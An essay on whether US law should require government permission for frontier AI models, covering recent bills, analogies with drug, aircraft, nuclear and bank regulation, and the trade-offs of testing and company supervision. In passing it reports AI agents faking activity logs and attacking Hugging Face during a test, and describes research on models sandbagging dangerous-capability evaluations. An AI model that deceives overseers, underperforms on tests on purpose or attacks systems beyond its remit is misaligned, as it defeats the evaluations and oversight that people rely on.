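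Two years later, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

The leaders of the 2023 subcommittee, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework that September. An independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, but the framework didn't specify what test results a model would need.

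Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced on 29 September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and provide information on request, including model weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This comes close to licensing, but the Act does not appear to let officials reject a model that does badly in the tests. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has included an Energy Department testing programme in a wider proposal that also covers children's safety online.

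California's vetoed SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably risky releases but left the developer to judge the risk. Under a licensing system, an official would judge the risk before the release.

### A ban, then a pause, then permits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban one kind of AI and require permission for many others.

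According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

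Even the later definition leaves a lot to interpretation. If "human" means an average adult, a model that writes better code, translates more languages and answers legal questions more accurately than most people may already be close to the threshold. If it means the best expert in each field, the threshold is much further away. A developer also can't be sure whether a model will cross the threshold until after training it, and by then the developer may have broken the law.

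The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three such characteristics: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the deception criterion could cover existing models, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs in July. Someone would have to decide how much deception triggers the ban.

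The bill would immediately pause development of other advanced systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. At the price Heim and Koessler used, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost only about $7 million, and the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025. The pause would therefore stop work at many more companies than the handful that SB 53 covers.

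The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving jobs empty, or shorten it by quickly filling the department with people who would write lenient rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department, but Congress would let the department decide what evidence is good enough. That is a large gap in a bill that could send people to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means being forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders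 Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

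Other Democrats are working on related plans for the next Congress. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna intends to propose a ban on models that can recursively improve themselves. The ban would last until certain federal safeguards exist, and his bill would also create criminal penalties for employees who release unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

### Jayapal's charter for AI companies

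Representative Pramila Jayapal published her National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. It would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States, and a company that broke the charter's conditions could lose it. The Act is a framework, not an introduced bill, although Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* calls it a bill.

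Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal under which Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Each company would need reapproval every ten years.

Companies would also need federal approval before releasing a high-risk system, and would have to demonstrate the system's safety in isolated government testing facilities. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown system, which federal inspectors could order them to use.

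Jayapal models her charters on those of national banks, but since 1863 the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury official, has granted those under a general law, rather than Congress. Before that, state legislatures often chartered banks one at a time, and some bankers got their charters through bribes or political connections. Jayapal's proposal would bring back some of the temptation to seek charters that way. If each approval took an ordinary Act of Congress, 41 senators could also put a company out of business by refusing to end debate.

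Many of the conditions have little to do with catastrophic risk. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both, so Google would have to separate its models from its data centres and chips. It also could not run a search engine. Company boards would need a union representative and a public-interest advocate. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) justifies this breadth by arguing that AI's harms share causes, including surveillance, market power and the pursuit of profit.

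That may be true of privacy and competition, but breaking up Google would not make it easier to tell whether a model can help build a biological weapon. With everything in one charter, a legislator who supports safety tests but opposes union board seats also has to reject both. The framework does not define "AI company," so it is unclear whether a hospital that builds its own scheduling model would need a charter.

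### What other industries must show first

American law already requires permission in several industries where mistakes can kill people or wipe out their savings. The sizes below are approximate and are from 2024, except the figure for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

| | What the applicant must show | Who inspects | Size of the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medicines | That the drug is safe for its intended use and works, usually through clinical trials | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | $7 billion a year, including its work on food and other products |
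| Aircraft designs | That the design meets detailed airworthiness standards | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates some checks to manufacturers' employees | 7,000 staff in its safety branch |
| Nuclear reactors | Reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with resident inspectors at operating plants | 2,800 staff and nearly $1 billion a year |
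| National banks | Enough capital, competent managers and a credible business plan | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | 3,500 staff and $1.2 billion a year |
| Frontier AI | Nothing, before a release | CAISI and other agencies, if the developer agrees | $10 million initial budget for CAISI |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spends nearly a hundred times the initial budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to regulate an industry with about 94 operating power reactors. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the House draft of June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, about a tenth of the NRC's budget.

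People also understand less about what can go wrong with AI than they do in these industries. Engineers know what loads a wing must bear and can bend one until it breaks. A drug company tests a fixed chemical on patients with a particular disease. A frontier model can attempt almost any task people can put into words, and its developer may change it a month after launch.

Licensing does not guarantee safety even in a mature industry. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX after relying partly on Boeing's own employees to check it, and 346 people died in the two crashes that followed.

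### Is a food truck more regulated than an AI company?

Casar claims that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Campaigners often make the same comparison with restaurants or sandwich shops.

Food trucks face stricter rules on permission and inspection than frontier AI developers do. A food truck usually needs a health permit before it sells anything. An inspector can arrive without notice, check the fridge temperature and close the truck immediately if there is sewage on the floor. No law written for AI gives officials equivalent powers over a frontier developer.

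The comparison is wrong if it means that food truck operators are subject to more law overall than frontier AI developers. No food truck operator has to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, and few face export controls, securities law or a $1 million fine for a late report.

A health department licenses a food truck and inspects its kitchen, but doesn't approve each new sandwich. The comparison with food trucks is therefore a better argument for licensing AI companies than for approving each of their models.

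### The argument for approving each model

The case for requiring approval of each model depends on four premises:

1. The worst harms from AI can't be undone.
2. Penalties after the event don't deter developers enough.
3. Tests can tell acceptable models from dangerous ones.
4. A regulator could apply the tests competently and fairly.

Supporters of requiring permission include Markus Anderljung and his co-authors, who argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that governments might need to license the release, and perhaps the development, of frontier models. They were particularly worried that models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly and spread quickly once available. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have gone further, proposing that high-risk AI be unlawful until its developer justifies it.

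### Can anyone undo the worst harms?

A court can order compensation for a hacked company, but not for most victims of a pandemic. A developer also cannot recall a model's weights after thousands of people have copied them.

The history of thalidomide shows that reviewing a product before it is sold can prevent harm. In 1960 an American company applied to sell this sedative, which was already popular in Europe. The law then let a company sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

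But delay can also do irreversible harm. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, although other economists later attributed part of the fall to other causes. Patients who died waiting for a useful drug could not be compensated either. An AI model that speeds up medical research could save lives, and some of those lives would be lost if a regulator held it back for a year.

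This objection is strong against a slow process for every model, but weaker against a hold on the few models that might help kill millions, because the possible loss is so much larger than the usual harm from a few months' delay. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, for example by improving cyber defences, because they expect attempts to contain AI capabilities to fail eventually. Resilience is worth paying for, but it takes time to build, and requiring a licence could provide some of that time.

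### Do later penalties deter enough?

Jayapal's office argues that fines do not repair the damage or truly deter companies from causing more. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1984 that lawsuits also deter too little when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, or might not be sued.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $100 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the danger would therefore be worth its cost to society but not to the developer's shareholders.

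Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks courts could close much of this gap. He proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. A developer whose AI agents broke into a hospital's computers might then pay for the disaster it had risked as well as for the break-in. Developers might also have to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their safeguards.

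Weil's proposal would improve deterrence without holding back harmless models. But a court would have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been, which is the same difficult judgement a licensing agency would make, only later and with less technical help. The proposal also depends on a warning incident coming before the catastrophe. Insurance alone wouldn't solve these problems, since no insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim.

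### Can tests pick out the dangerous models?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model. A model lacks the information to distinguish a legitimate business's request for a persuasive email from a scammer's, so no test of the model alone can settle whether the email is dangerous. Their argument is right for everyday abilities but less convincing for rare ones, such as guiding a novice through making a deadly virus. Newsom's similar objection to SB 1047 has the same weakness.

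A model may also score lower on a test than it could. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues got language models to underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge while scoring normally on others. A dishonest developer could use this to pass a review, and a sufficiently capable model might underperform unprompted. Evaluators can partly guard against this by asking for the weights and training the model further to bring out what it can do.

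Even a fairly good test would block many acceptable models if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose developers submit 20 models in a year and one is dangerous. The test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. On average it would flag 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 acceptable ones, so about two-thirds of the models it blocked would be acceptable.

The test could still be worthwhile. If each mistaken delay cost $5 billion, the regulator's mistakes would cost $9.5 billion a year. The test would pay for itself if the expected harm from releasing the dangerous model exceeded about $10.6 billion. A model that could help cause a pandemic would clearly pass that threshold, but it is harder to tell whether one that might help with office break-ins would.

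Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that it is also hard to say what the regulator would be approving, because a developer can keep changing a model after approval, whereas a pill's formula stays the same. Reviewing every change would give the regulator more applications than it could handle, but approval would soon mean little if no changes were reviewed.

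Current tests can justify holding back some models but cannot certify the rest as safe. If a model does well at a realistic task in weapons design, officials have solid evidence of danger, but failure shows only that these evaluators could not get the model to succeed.

### Could a regulator do the job?

Neel Guha, Daniel Ho and other Stanford researchers doubted in 2023 that the government had the expertise to license AI, and warned that licensing could shut out competitors. CAISI's small budget supports their doubt about expertise. Congress could pay for more staff, as it did in 1992 by letting the FDA charge drug companies fees, but a licensing agency would still compete for engineers with some of the world's richest companies.

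Licensing also favours large companies, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, spent about $500 million preparing its design and application for NRC certification, and the review then took more than three years. If getting a model approved cost even $50 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on approval, while one with $60 million in revenue would spend most of it.

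Large companies can also gain influence over the regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Critics suspected that Altman wanted licensing in 2023 for this reason. His later opposition does not fully fit that theory, since OpenAI was much larger by then. But a company could want licensing to keep rivals out, then oppose it once it seemed likely to slow the company's own releases.

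Exempting small developers until they approach the frontier would lower the barrier to entry. Banning officials from moving straight into jobs at the companies they regulate would help prevent regulatory capture. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework already included conflict-of-interest rules.

Political abuse is harder to prevent. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column that takes the dangers of AI seriously, warns that a cabinet department with power over every advanced model could become politicised. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a reasonable fear. A bipartisan commission would be safer than a single secretary, but not completely safe. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the NRC, which Congress had designed to be independent. A licensing law would need at least published standards, written reasons for each refusal and a quick appeal to a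 court.

### Foreign rivals and open models

An American licence would not bind developers in China, who might build the same dangerous model a little later, out of American inspectors' reach. Casar acknowledges that this is why some people in the technology industry oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement.

Sanders replies that the two countries could negotiate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. The comparison gives reason to hope that rivals will talk, but less reason to hope that they can enforce an agreement, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing. The weakest feature of his bill is that it would start the American pause immediately, before any agreement existed. A short review before release would reduce American companies' lead much less.

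However, competition is a poor argument against every kind of permission. China already requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Officials mainly check for politically forbidden content, but the requirement has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing strong models.

If a regulator refuses to approve the open release of a model, Americans may still be able to download a comparable foreign one. Refusal therefore loses most of its value once foreign developers have caught up.

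A ban on publishing weights without permission would also face a free-speech challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges decided, so the question remains open.

### Licensing the company instead

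A regulator could avoid some of these problems by supervising the company. Dean Ball, who worked on the White House's AI Action Plan, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2025 that frontier regulation should focus on large developers, identified by a measure such as their spending on AI research. They pointed out that much of the danger comes from what a company does across all its models, including those it never releases. Their argument is about whom to regulate and does not depend on licensing, but it fits well with it.

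The Comptroller of the Currency approves a bank and its managers, and examiners then monitor how the bank handles risk without approving each loan. An AI regulator could similarly assess whether a developer can protect its model weights, monitor its agents during training, shut a model down, and stop managers from overruling safety staff to meet a launch date. Inspectors can check these things now, without first working out how to prove a model safe.

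Inspectors working at AI companies could also catch problems earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a review before public release might have come too late. An inspector at OpenAI could have asked about the irregular activity in May.

A well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and supervisors can record problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it. They had noticed many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

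Supervisors also need penalties they would be willing to use. Withdrawing the licence of a company whose models run in thousands of hospitals and banks would do so much damage that officials might never do it. Smaller penalties, such as capping the computation a developer may use until it fixes its monitoring, would be more credible.

The best version would license the few largest developers and let the regulator hold back an individual model when tests find a specific, severe danger, such as substantial help with biological weapons. Unlike an emergency order, the hold would not require the harm to be imminent. The regulator would have to show the danger within a fixed time, or the developer could go ahead. This would leave some risk from models whose dangers the tests miss, but officials would not have to certify that a model is safe, which nobody yet knows how to do.
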